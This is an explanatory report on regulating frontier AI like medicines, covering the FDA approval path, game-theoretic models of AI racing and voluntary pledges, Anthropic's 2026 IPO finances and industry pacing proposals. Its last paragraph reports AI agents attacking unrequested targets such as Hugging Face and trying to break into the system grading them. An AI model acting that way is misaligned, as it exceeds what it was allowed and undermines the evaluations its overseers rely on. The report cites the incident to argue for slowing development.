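# Voluntary AI safety pledges, competitive racing, and the case for regulating AI as medicines are regulated

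## How a medicine and an AI model each reach the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A small number of companies, called developers, train such models and compete to release the next one first. These developers have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and withhold them if necessary. These promises are called voluntary pledges because no law enforces them. Since about 2023, people have debated whether pledges can restrain companies that are racing one another. One recurring proposal is to regulate frontier models as governments regulate new medicines. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the industry, made this proposal at a US congressional hearing in 2023 (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*).

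In October 2026 an American developer could train a frontier model, decide for itself that the model was safe enough, and sell it without a US regulator's approval, though it might have to publish or report information about the model. A drug company needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to start testing a new drug in people, and needed the agency's permission again, years later, to sell it. Congress built this system over the twentieth century, largely in response to medicines that had killed or maimed the people who took them.

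### A new medicine

A medicine begins in the laboratory, where a company finds a molecule that seems to act on a disease and tests it on cells and animals to learn what dose does harm and to which organs. At this stage the company alone decides whether to continue. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, modelled the whole development process using federal databases, trial contracts and published estimates. They allow about two and a half years for this early work and assume that 68% of candidates go on to human trials.

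Before anyone takes the drug, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application (IND). According to *Step 3*, an FDA guide for the public, the application contains the animal results, manufacturing details, the plan of each proposed study and any earlier data from humans. The agency has 30 days to review it, then either lets the trial begin or imposes a clinical hold, for instance because volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or because the application contains too little information about the risks. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments that improve the trial. A local institutional review board, a panel of scientists and lay members, must also approve the study plan and check that volunteers know what they are consenting to.

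The FDA is trying to speed up this step. In September 2026 it opened a pilot scheme in which its staff read parts of an application as they become ready, and outside research institutions help prepare those parts (FDA, 2026). The scheme keeps the 30-day review and the agency's power to stop the trial.

Human trials then run in three phases. Phase I tests how the body handles the drug and how much of it people can tolerate, usually in healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are tested in cancer patients from the start. Phase II tests the drug in people with the disease to find side effects and first signs of benefit, but its trials are too small to prove that the drug works. Phase III trials are designed to show whether it does. They also produce most of the safety data, because a rare side effect may show up only in a large group followed for a long time. In the table below, the first figure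 in each cell is the FDA's general guide and the figure in brackets is the average in Sertkaya and colleagues.

| Stage | People per trial | Duration | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 (51) | several months (27.8 months) | about 70% (60.2%) |
| Phase II | up to several hundred (235) | several months to 2 years (34.0 months) | about 33% (35.9%) |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 (630) | 1 to 4 years (38.0 months) | 25–30% (65.5%) |
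| FDA review | none | 6 to 10 months (16.2 months) | no figure (88.3%) |

Some of the figures in the table differ because the FDA gives the length of one study, while Sertkaya and colleagues give the length of the whole phase, which often contains two or three studies. The Phase III gap is harder to explain. Combined, the FDA's percentages mean that 6 or 7 in every 100 drugs that enter Phase I would get through Phase III, compared with 14 under Sertkaya and colleagues' peer-reviewed figures. The FDA's guide gives no source or period for its percentages, so the peer-reviewed figures deserve more weight.

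On those figures, a drug candidate in the laboratory has about an 8.5% chance of reaching the market (0.68 × 0.602 × 0.359 × 0.655 × 0.883), and a drug that has reached its first human trial has about a 12.5% chance. Because the phases overlap, their lengths can't be added to get the total time. Measured from the start of each stage to the start of the next, the average path takes 117 months, a little under ten years, of which about seven follow the first human dose.

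In 2026 the FDA changed how much evidence it normally expects from Phase III. It had customarily asked for two convincing trials, and its public guide still does. In February Prasad and Makary (2026), who then held senior posts at the FDA, Makary as commissioner, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would normally be enough if other evidence supports it, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from related medicines. They acknowledge that a second trial guards against chance. If a drug does nothing, a single trial will still favour it by luck about 250 times in 10,000, while two independent trials will both do so only about 6 times in 10,000, because 0.025 × 0.025 is roughly 0.0006. But they argue that developers no longer test inert substances more or less blindly, and that a badly designed trial misleads however often it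 is repeated. The FDA can still demand a second trial, for example when the way a drug works is not well understood. Makary lost his post in May, but the agency issued draft guidance to the same effect in June, as BioSpace's *HHS debuts ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials* reported.

When the company believes it has its proof, it submits a New Drug Application, which contains the results of every study, good or bad, along with the proposed label and directions for use. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. A standard review takes ten months and a priority review takes six. For a drug with a new active ingredient, those months start at the end of the 60 days, so the company waits twelve or eight months in all, according to the consultancy ProPharma's guide *What to Expect During the NDA Review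 Process*.

Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists each review their own part of the file. As the FDA's *Step 4* describes, inspectors also visit trial sites and look for invented, altered or withheld data. Other inspectors visit the factory. When the evidence is hard to interpret, the agency may call a committee of outside experts, which advises in public. The review team makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. The agency then either approves the application or sends a "complete response letter", which rejects it in its present form. A company that receives this letter can supply what is missing, appeal or give up.

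The FDA's review of a drug can take more or less time than usual. Vertex Pharmaceuticals answered a question from the agency late in the review of its kidney drug povetacicept, and the FDA treated the answer as a major amendment and delayed its decision by three months, according to BioSpace's *FDA names new temp leader, Summit rebounds from rejection*. Under a voucher scheme that began in June 2025, the agency aims to take one or two months to review drugs that match national priorities. By June 2026 it had approved seven drugs under the scheme, and patient, industry and trade groups were asking for a pause because they could not see how officials chose the drugs.

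The FDA approves a medicine for a specific use in a specific group of patients. The agency and the company agree on the wording of the label, which sets out the grounds for approval and how best to use the drug, and the law forbids the company to advertise any other use. For a prescription medicine, a doctor must also agree. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, notes that physicians and insurers have acted as a second line of defence where the FDA's review fell short.

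Even a large trial leaves much unknown, and the FDA's *Step 5* says that complete information about a drug's safety is impossible at the time of approval. The agency therefore collects reports of harm from doctors, patients and manufacturers through its MedWatch programme, and searches health records and insurance claims for patterns. It inspects factories, sometimes without warning. A company that wants to change the formula, strength or label generally has to apply again. The FDA can also require further trials (Phase IV), add warnings or take the drug off the market. The system has been weaker after approval than before it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

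Earlier estimates of the cost of developing a drug, as listed by Sertkaya and colleagues, run from $314 million to $4.46 billion. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the estimates include. Sertkaya and colleagues put the cash that a company spends on one successful drug at $172.7 million, in 2018 dollars. To include the cost of failures, they divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug at that stage will reach the market. Laboratory and animal work, for example, costs about $11.8 million per candidate; since 8.5% of candidates succeed, that comes to about $139 million per approved drug. Adding up the adjusted costs of every stage gives $515.8 million. Including what investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime, at 11% a year above inflation, brings the figure to $879.3 million, with a margin of error from about $417 million to $1.3 billion. FDA review accounts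 for only $2.6 million of the original $172.7 million, compared with $89.3 million for Phase III.

Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, instead compared what 264 firms told investors they had spent on research with the number of months patients spent in those firms' trials. They then applied the resulting cost per patient-month to 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. After the same kinds of adjustment, the median drug cost $708 million and the mean was $1.31 billion. Leaving out two drugs lowers the mean to $950 million. The much-quoted figure of $2.8 billion covers only drugs that companies discovered themselves, and it relies on internal company figures that outsiders cannot check. The best-supported estimate for a typical drug is therefore $700 million to $900 million, though a few drugs cost far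 more. The estimates remain disputed partly because the industry cites high costs to defend high prices.

### A frontier model

No statute sets the stages for an AI model. Developers have nevertheless settled into a common order of work.

Developing an AI model starts with pre-training. The developer gathers a vast body of text, computer code, images and other data, and runs a program over it for weeks or months in a data centre full of specialised chips. The program adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the many numbers that determine how the model responds, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in the data. The developer doesn't choose the model's abilities one by one, and discovers many of them only by trying the model out afterwards. The company's managers decide when to begin and how much to spend. A run of this size is hard to hide from the supplier of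 the computing power, as Carpenter and Ezell note, but the company doesn't need approval from the supplier or the government.

After pre-training, a model can continue a text plausibly but is not yet much use as an assistant. The developer then trains it further by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for answers that people or other models rate highly, and setting it tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Again, the developer sets the goals and decides when the result is good enough.

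Employees may then use the model to write software, analyse experiments or help build its successor. This use within the company, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. It can begin while testing is still under way, and outsiders may not know about it. Carpenter and Ezell point to the risk of theft even if the model is never released. Hardly anyone has reason to steal an abandoned drug, but a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product.

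Before release, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation may be a set of questions on a dangerous subject, such as handling viruses, or a task in a simulated computer network. In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make the model behave harmfully. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings directly, though Carpenter and Ezell found in 2024 that such research had mostly been done on small models. The developer's own staff do much of this work, but outside specialists and government institutes may take part on terms agreed with the developer.

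The developer usually handles a bad test result under its safety framework, a written policy that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards it promises. The company writes this policy, judges whether a model has reached one of the levels, and can revise the text. It also decides much of what to tell the public about the tests. Carpenter and Ezell described the disclosures of 2024 as inconsistent and incomplete, and warned that companies might not have recorded some internal testing at all. As a result, nobody can use public records to compile a table of durations, costs and failure rates for frontier models, as economists have done for drugs.

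Developers commonly release a model in stages. A few chosen customers or testers may get it first, then paying subscribers, then other companies, which build products on it through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to send requests to another. The developer can pause if something goes wrong early. Developers do not have to name a purpose for which the model is safe and effective, and AI Now observes that makers of general-purpose systems seldom make specific, testable claims. They write terms of use and can cut off customers who break them.

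A developer can also change a model after release, as long as the model runs on computers the developer controls. It can retrain the model, alter the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, tighten or loosen the filters around it, or withdraw it, sometimes within hours. The developer does not need to file a new application with anyone to do this, and the product's name may stay the same.

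Companies other than the developer also change the model. A company that uses a model in its own product is a deployer. It may fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on material the company chooses. It may also add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act in many steps. Either can change what the model can do, and so how dangerous it is. Deployers make these decisions themselves, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that they often do so with less expertise than the developer and without access to its private information about the model.

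Some developers go further and publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it in private and modify it, including by training away its refusals. The developer decides whether to publish, but cannot recall the copies afterward.

### The two paths side by side

The next table pairs the steps by the order in which they happen. It doesn't show whether an evaluation can do for a model what a clinical trial does for a drug.

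| Step | New medicine in the United States | Frontier model in the United States, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Laboratory and animal work. The company decides. | Pre-training and further training. The developer decides. |
| First use by people | Phase I, after an IND. The FDA and a review board must both allow it. | Internal deployment. The developer decides. |
| Main tests | Phases II and III. The company runs them, and the FDA sees the plans and can stop them. | Evaluations. The developer chooses the tests, the testers and the consequences. |
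| Going on sale | New Drug Application. The FDA decides. | Staged release. The developer decides. |
| Permitted uses | The FDA approves the label, and a doctor prescribes. | The developer writes terms of use, and customers choose their own purposes. |
| Later changes | Supplemental application. The FDA decides. | Updates by the developer; fine-tuning and scaffolding by deployers. Each decides for itself. |
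| Evidence of harm after release | Reports to the FDA, inspections, further trials that the FDA can require. | Mainly the developer's own monitoring of the models it hosts. |
| Withdrawal | The company or the FDA can take the drug off the market. | The developer can switch off a model it hosts. Nobody can recall open weights. |

### Pledges, licences and approval

A voluntary pledge, whether one company makes it or several make it jointly, does not legally change anything in the right-hand column. The developer still makes every decision, but it has said in advance how it intends to make some of them. A safety framework that no statute requires is a pledge of this kind.

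Licensing authorises a firm or an activity. A medical board, for example, licenses a doctor to practise but does not examine each prescription. The AI proposals that Carpenter and Ezell survey would require a licence to develop or deploy the most capable models, or to operate a large data centre. Many writers on AI also use "licensing" to mean permission for one particular model, so it helps to check what each proposed licence would cover.

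Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to carry out tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take all, part or none of that step. This combines compulsory testing with a veto, and much regulation has only one of the two. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, required developers to report certain test results to the government but gave no official the power to refuse a release. An office can refuse an ordinary business permit, but it doesn't require the applicant to run any experiments.

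According to Carpenter and Ezell, joining the two parts changes how companies behave. A drug company runs its trials to the regulator's specification because it cannot sell the drug without the results. It also tests more than it otherwise would, since the regulator is likely to want more proof before a launch than the company would. Because the newest drugs earn the most, even a profitable company depends on the regulator's next decision and has reason to keep a good reputation with it.

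The definition leaves open when the veto applies. American drug law provides for one veto before the first human trial and another before sale. For a frontier model, a legislature could place the veto before release, before certain modifications, or as early as the start of a large training run.

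## How competition erodes safety, and when a promise can hold

A developer that keeps a promise to test for longer, or to hold a model back, loses time to its rivals. If no developer will accept that loss, safety research suffers too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why with a simple model by Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as the capability of its best model stays within its "safety range", the level of capability it can handle safely. Researchers need time to extend that range. When developers rush from one level of capability to the next, researchers have less time at each level and reach every later one knowing less about safety than they otherwise would. A developer that is about to leave its safety range has to stop, but in a race it loses ground to its rivals if it does.

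This can happen even if every company understands the danger and would rather go slower. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why, and when a promise of restraint can hold.

### Two companies in a race

Suppose two companies develop AI in rounds. In each round, each company either races or restrains itself, which means testing fully and waiting if the tests go badly. The table gives one company's profit for the round in arbitrary units, and the other company faces the same payoffs.

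| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains** | 7 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 10 | 3 |

If the companies play only once, each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A company that races earns 10 instead of 7 if its rival holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both companies therefore race and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 7 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise made beforehand does not help, because neither company loses anything by breaking it.

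Repeating the game can change the result. Let the discount factor, d, be the value today of one unit of next round's profit. Suppose each company restrains itself as long as the other does, and races forever after the first breach (a "grim trigger"). A company that keeps its promise earns 7 in every round, which is worth 7/(1 − d) today. A company that breaks it earns 10 once and 3 in every later round, which is worth 10 + 3d/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as profitable if d is at least (10 − 7)/(10 − 3), or about 0.43.

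Two companies can thus keep a promise without a law to enforce it, if they expect to go on competing and care enough about later profits. They may still break it, because a company that expects its rival to race in every round does best to race too, no matter how high d is.

The threat of retaliation works only if the rival notices the breach. If a company can hide its cheating for four rounds, it collects 10 in each of them before the punishment starts. Restraint then holds only if d⁴ is at least 3/7, which means d must be at least about 0.81.

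A penalty can make restraint the better choice even in a single round. Racing yields 3 more than restraint whatever the rival does, so the expected penalty must exceed 3. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine must exceed 6, and if they catch one in ten, it must exceed 30. The penalty can come from a court or from customers who leave a company that broke its word.

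Companies in an AI race may also doubt that there will be many more rounds. One of them might build a system so far ahead that its rivals can't catch up, leaving them unable to retaliate. This possibility lowers d. A company that values next round's profit at 0.95, but sees a 20% chance that somebody wins the race first, has an effective d of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. That is high enough for restraint if breaches are detected immediately, but not if they stay hidden for four rounds. A bigger prize also makes cheating more tempting. If a company earned 30 instead of 10 by racing alone, restraint would need a d of about 0.85 even with immediate detection.

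So far the example has assumed that the danger from AI doesn't affect the companies' own profits. Suppose instead that whenever either company races, there is a 40% chance of a disaster that wipes out the profits of both. Racing alone then earns 6 on average and racing together earns 1.8, while joint restraint still earns 7. A company that trusts its rival to hold back now has no reason to cheat, but one that expects its rival to race will still race. This is called an assurance game. A company will hold back if it thinks the probability p that its rival will do the same is at least about 64%, the point at which 7p equals 6p + 1.8(1 − p).

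Promises are much more useful in an assurance game, where companies need good information about each other more than they need punishments. An inspector who confirms that the rival is holding back can be enough. With the payoffs above, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster passes 30%. Two executives with the same view of the market may therefore be playing different games if they disagree about that chance.

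### "Racing to the precipice"

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out a model that many later studies of AI races start from. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, in which case the winner gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

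The model also includes "enmity", e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, so at e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A team gains little by cutting safety when μ is high, because ability mostly decides the race. When μ is close to zero, the winner is decided by who takes the most risk, and every team abandons precautions entirely.

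In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

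Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows results from their formulas for a race with μ = 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
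| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity makes every race in the table safer. More teams make a race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

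The authors were surprised to find that, in their model, risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. They add that secrecy can damage the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that the first AI decides everything, cutting safety always brings speed, all teams dislike one another equally, and no customer or regulator intervenes. Most importantly, the model assumes that each team chooses its level of safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out this limit in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also treats the model as a static game. In a static game, no team can keep a promise for a while, then break it and face the consequences. The model therefore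 explains why racing is dangerous but is little help in judging whether a pledge can stop it.

### What cooperation needs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that favour cooperation. One, high trust, concerns what each company expects of the other. The remaining four correspond to the payoffs in the two-company game:

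- With a shared upside, joint restraint pays well. Raising the 7 to 8 lowers the d that restraint needs from 0.43 to 0.29.
- With a shared downside, joint racing pays badly. Lowering the 3 to 1 brings the threshold to 0.33.
- With low advantage, a company gains little by racing alone. Lowering the 10 to 8 brings the threshold to 0.20.
- With low exposure, a company loses little by holding back alone. This does not affect the threshold for d, but it makes trust easier. In the assurance game above, if the company that restrains alone earned 1 instead of 0, it would need only 44% confidence in its rival instead of 64%.

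According to Askell and colleagues, some obstacles to cooperation are mistakes that better information could correct. People may dismiss the risks, focus only on who is ahead, or believe that companies' interests conflict more than they do. Correcting these mistakes would help most in an assurance game. But if a company is right that it would profit by cheating, its incentives have to change.

Han and colleagues have studied similar questions with evolutionary models, in which players gradually copy whichever strategies earn most instead of calculating the best one. In the basic version, from *To regulate or not* (2019), teams must complete a number of development steps to win. A safe team pays extra at every step and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team avoids this cost and moves faster but risks a disaster of its own. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*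 (2020), the teams divide the market along the way in proportion to their speed, so an unsafe team moving at 1.5 would get 60% of the market against one safe rival. The unsafe team also risks being exposed, in which case customers refuse its product and it earns nothing.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) compares two ways to punish unsafe teams in this kind of race. Punishing everyone who takes risks can leave society worse off, which the paper treats as over-regulation. The alternative is to let each team choose whether to join a binding agreement to act safely, and to punish only those that join and then break it. In the short races the paper studies, this leads to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario, whether other teams or an institution impose the punishment.

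"Voluntary" in that title applies only to joining. A team that joins and then breaks the agreement faces a penalty, much like the penalty above 3 in the two-company game. A frontier developer that breaks a public pledge faces no such penalty unless customers, investors or other signatories impose one. The result is therefore good evidence for enforced agreements but gives little support to promises alone.

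### Models and experiments of 2026

Fudenberg and Koh study when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Society's ability to handle AI safely, the "safety threshold", rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than full racing speed. When the more advanced company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits rise at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

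The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two amounts of profit growth. The first, (1 − g)(α − β), is what each company gives up when both slow to the speed of safety progress. If the risk is lower than this, restraint cannot last. The second, (1 − g)α, is what a company gives up by slowing down alone. If the risk is higher than this, a company may gain by slowing down even against a rival that always races, and permanent racing by both is no longer stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1.

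Between them, racing and restraint are both stable, much as in an assurance game. Each company would prefer that both slow down, but neither wants to slow down if its rival is determined to race. The difference in earnings can be tiny. In one of the paper's examples, a leader earns 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races from the start.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that companies can hide their progress until they release a model. A longer delay before release lets a cheating company build a bigger lead before its rival responds. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of 0.9 while a company is above the threshold, restraint can survive a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time under their formula. If the risk is only 0.6, the longest tolerable delay falls to 0.09. Companies could shorten the delay by admitting an "embedded evaluator",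 an outside organisation that follows their internal work. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, a research group that tests frontier models.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes races more dangerous. But teams in their model choose only once, so they can use what they know only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies meet repeatedly and can use it to catch cheating. That model is the better guide to whether a pledge can last, because AI developers release one system after another. However, it includes only two companies and assumes that safety progresses at the same speed however much they spend on it. No one has measured the risk of disaster well enough to know which of the three zones real developers are in.

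Other recent work suggests that adding companies makes restraint harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) shows that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed. The paper divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, the harm that a company's risk-taking does to others, and the contest to come first.

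Competition can also improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several others that build competing products on it. Competition generally pushes the product makers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The model's supplier may spend too little, because others capture part of the benefit. Tsoy considers harms such as toxic answers, misinformation and malicious use. Customers can punish a product that insults them, but they have much less reason to reward a developer for reducing a remote risk to everybody.

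Experiments offer a little evidence about how people behave in such games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development without seeing each other's current choice. Unsafe development earns more in every round, and the player with the most progress at the end wins a prize of 100, but each unsafe choice adds to a risk that the player faces later. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. Laboratory volunteers may not behave like the directors of an AI company, but the result suggests that a company that is losing the race is the most likely to abandon a joint promise.

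### The market in late 2026

Few companies compete at the front of this market, which should make an agreement easier to reach. But none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the research institute Epoch AI puts freely downloadable models only about four months behind. This weakens the assumption that the first to arrive takes everything, and it limits what a company gains by racing alone. For the same reasons, a company that pauses alone can lose its place within months, and an agreement among the leaders would soon face pressure from companies outside it.

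The best financial evidence concerns Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, which published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported that it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier.

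Anthropic depends on new models for this income. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of one quarter's revenue. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures could slow it down relative to less careful competitors. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and could leave, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report based on Reuters' reading of an earlier version of the prospectus. In terms of the two-company game, these are signs of high exposure, meaning that a developer that holds back alone could lose a large part of its business within a year.

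Anthropic has also promised to pay for computing power, and published totals differ because they count different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares totals from Reuters and MarketWatch. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the computers. MarketWatch reported up to $807 billion, which includes potential spending on different terms. Yeni Şafak's figure of at least $417 billion in firm obligations is close to 80% of the Reuters total, so the two reports support each other. An amended filing in November put committed purchases and leases higher, at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

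Those payments for the coming year are about equal to a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, when Anthropic took in $16.96 billion. The bills will probably grow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic must pay much of this money even if it slows down, so slowing down would save little and could lose it sales to faster rivals.

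The pressure is not yet acute, however. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that its shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion. The company can therefore afford to pause for some months, though a long pause would be harder to finance.

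A stock-market listing usually gives investors more influence over a company, but Anthropic has limited that influence. Its seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters, though they can sell their shares. A trust with no financial stake in the company chooses a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a legal duty to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit of responsible AI development. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so it still has to persuade new public investors that it will grow.

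On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow training and release for as long as safety required and not to give in to business pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The company had already delayed training one powerful model over security concerns (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). But after a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) concludes that Anthropic will pace development only if the whole industry does, though it will accept embedded evaluators on its own. A company might take that position in an assurance game, where it needs only to know that others are holding back, or in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would also need someone to punish cheats.

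Mowshowitz also finds a claim in the prospectus that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Executives who believe this have reason to think the race may soon have a winner, and so to care less about retaliation in later rounds. In the two-company game, if both sides value next round's profit 95% as much as this round's and can see a breach at once, restraint holds until the chance that the race ends in any given round reaches about 55%. If a breach can stay hidden for four rounds, restraint fails when that chance reaches about 15%.

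## The view that AI companies can restrain themselves by agreement

Some leaders of frontier AI developers think their companies can escape the race by agreeing to slow down or to meet the same safety standards. Few of them reject legislation, but they argue that companies can agree sooner than Congress can pass a law, and that the people who build the models are best placed to write the first rules. The idea first appeared in open letters and essays. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a document based on it, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House.

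### Why companies might do it better

Much of the case for voluntary agreement is that AI develops faster than governments can legislate. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. By September he had written that companies should work together on standards while legislators do their part, because "passing laws can take time", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

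Congress has done little, which gives his view some support. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse over AI in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. The Joint Commitment, by contrast, went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week.

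Developers also know more than anyone else about their own models. Trump made this point after the signing, when he told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. A developer watches a model's abilities emerge during training, and if it hosts the model, it can tighten the safeguards within hours. It can rewrite its safety rules just as quickly when a new model turns out to have an ability nobody planned for, though it can also loosen them just as quickly.

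Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that other companies will struggle to catch up. If so, an agreement between these two would be enough to slow progress at the frontier, and each would have only one rival to monitor. But they could not hold back for long, because freely downloadable models are only about four months behind.

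Amodei also thinks restraint can spread without any agreement, in what he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

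This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, so it needs independent support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Recruits can most easily reward visible practices that rivals can copy with little sacrifice, such as publishing a safety policy. They are less likely to persuade a rival to hold back a finished model for three months.

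### The pacing proposals of 2026

Employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and set out his own plan. He wants companies to continue training models, but to take enough time to align each one, which means making it behave as they intend, and to build safeguards around it. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

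Amodei says two developments changed his mind about the need to slow down. First, since roughly the summer, AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors, and progress had become drastically faster. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

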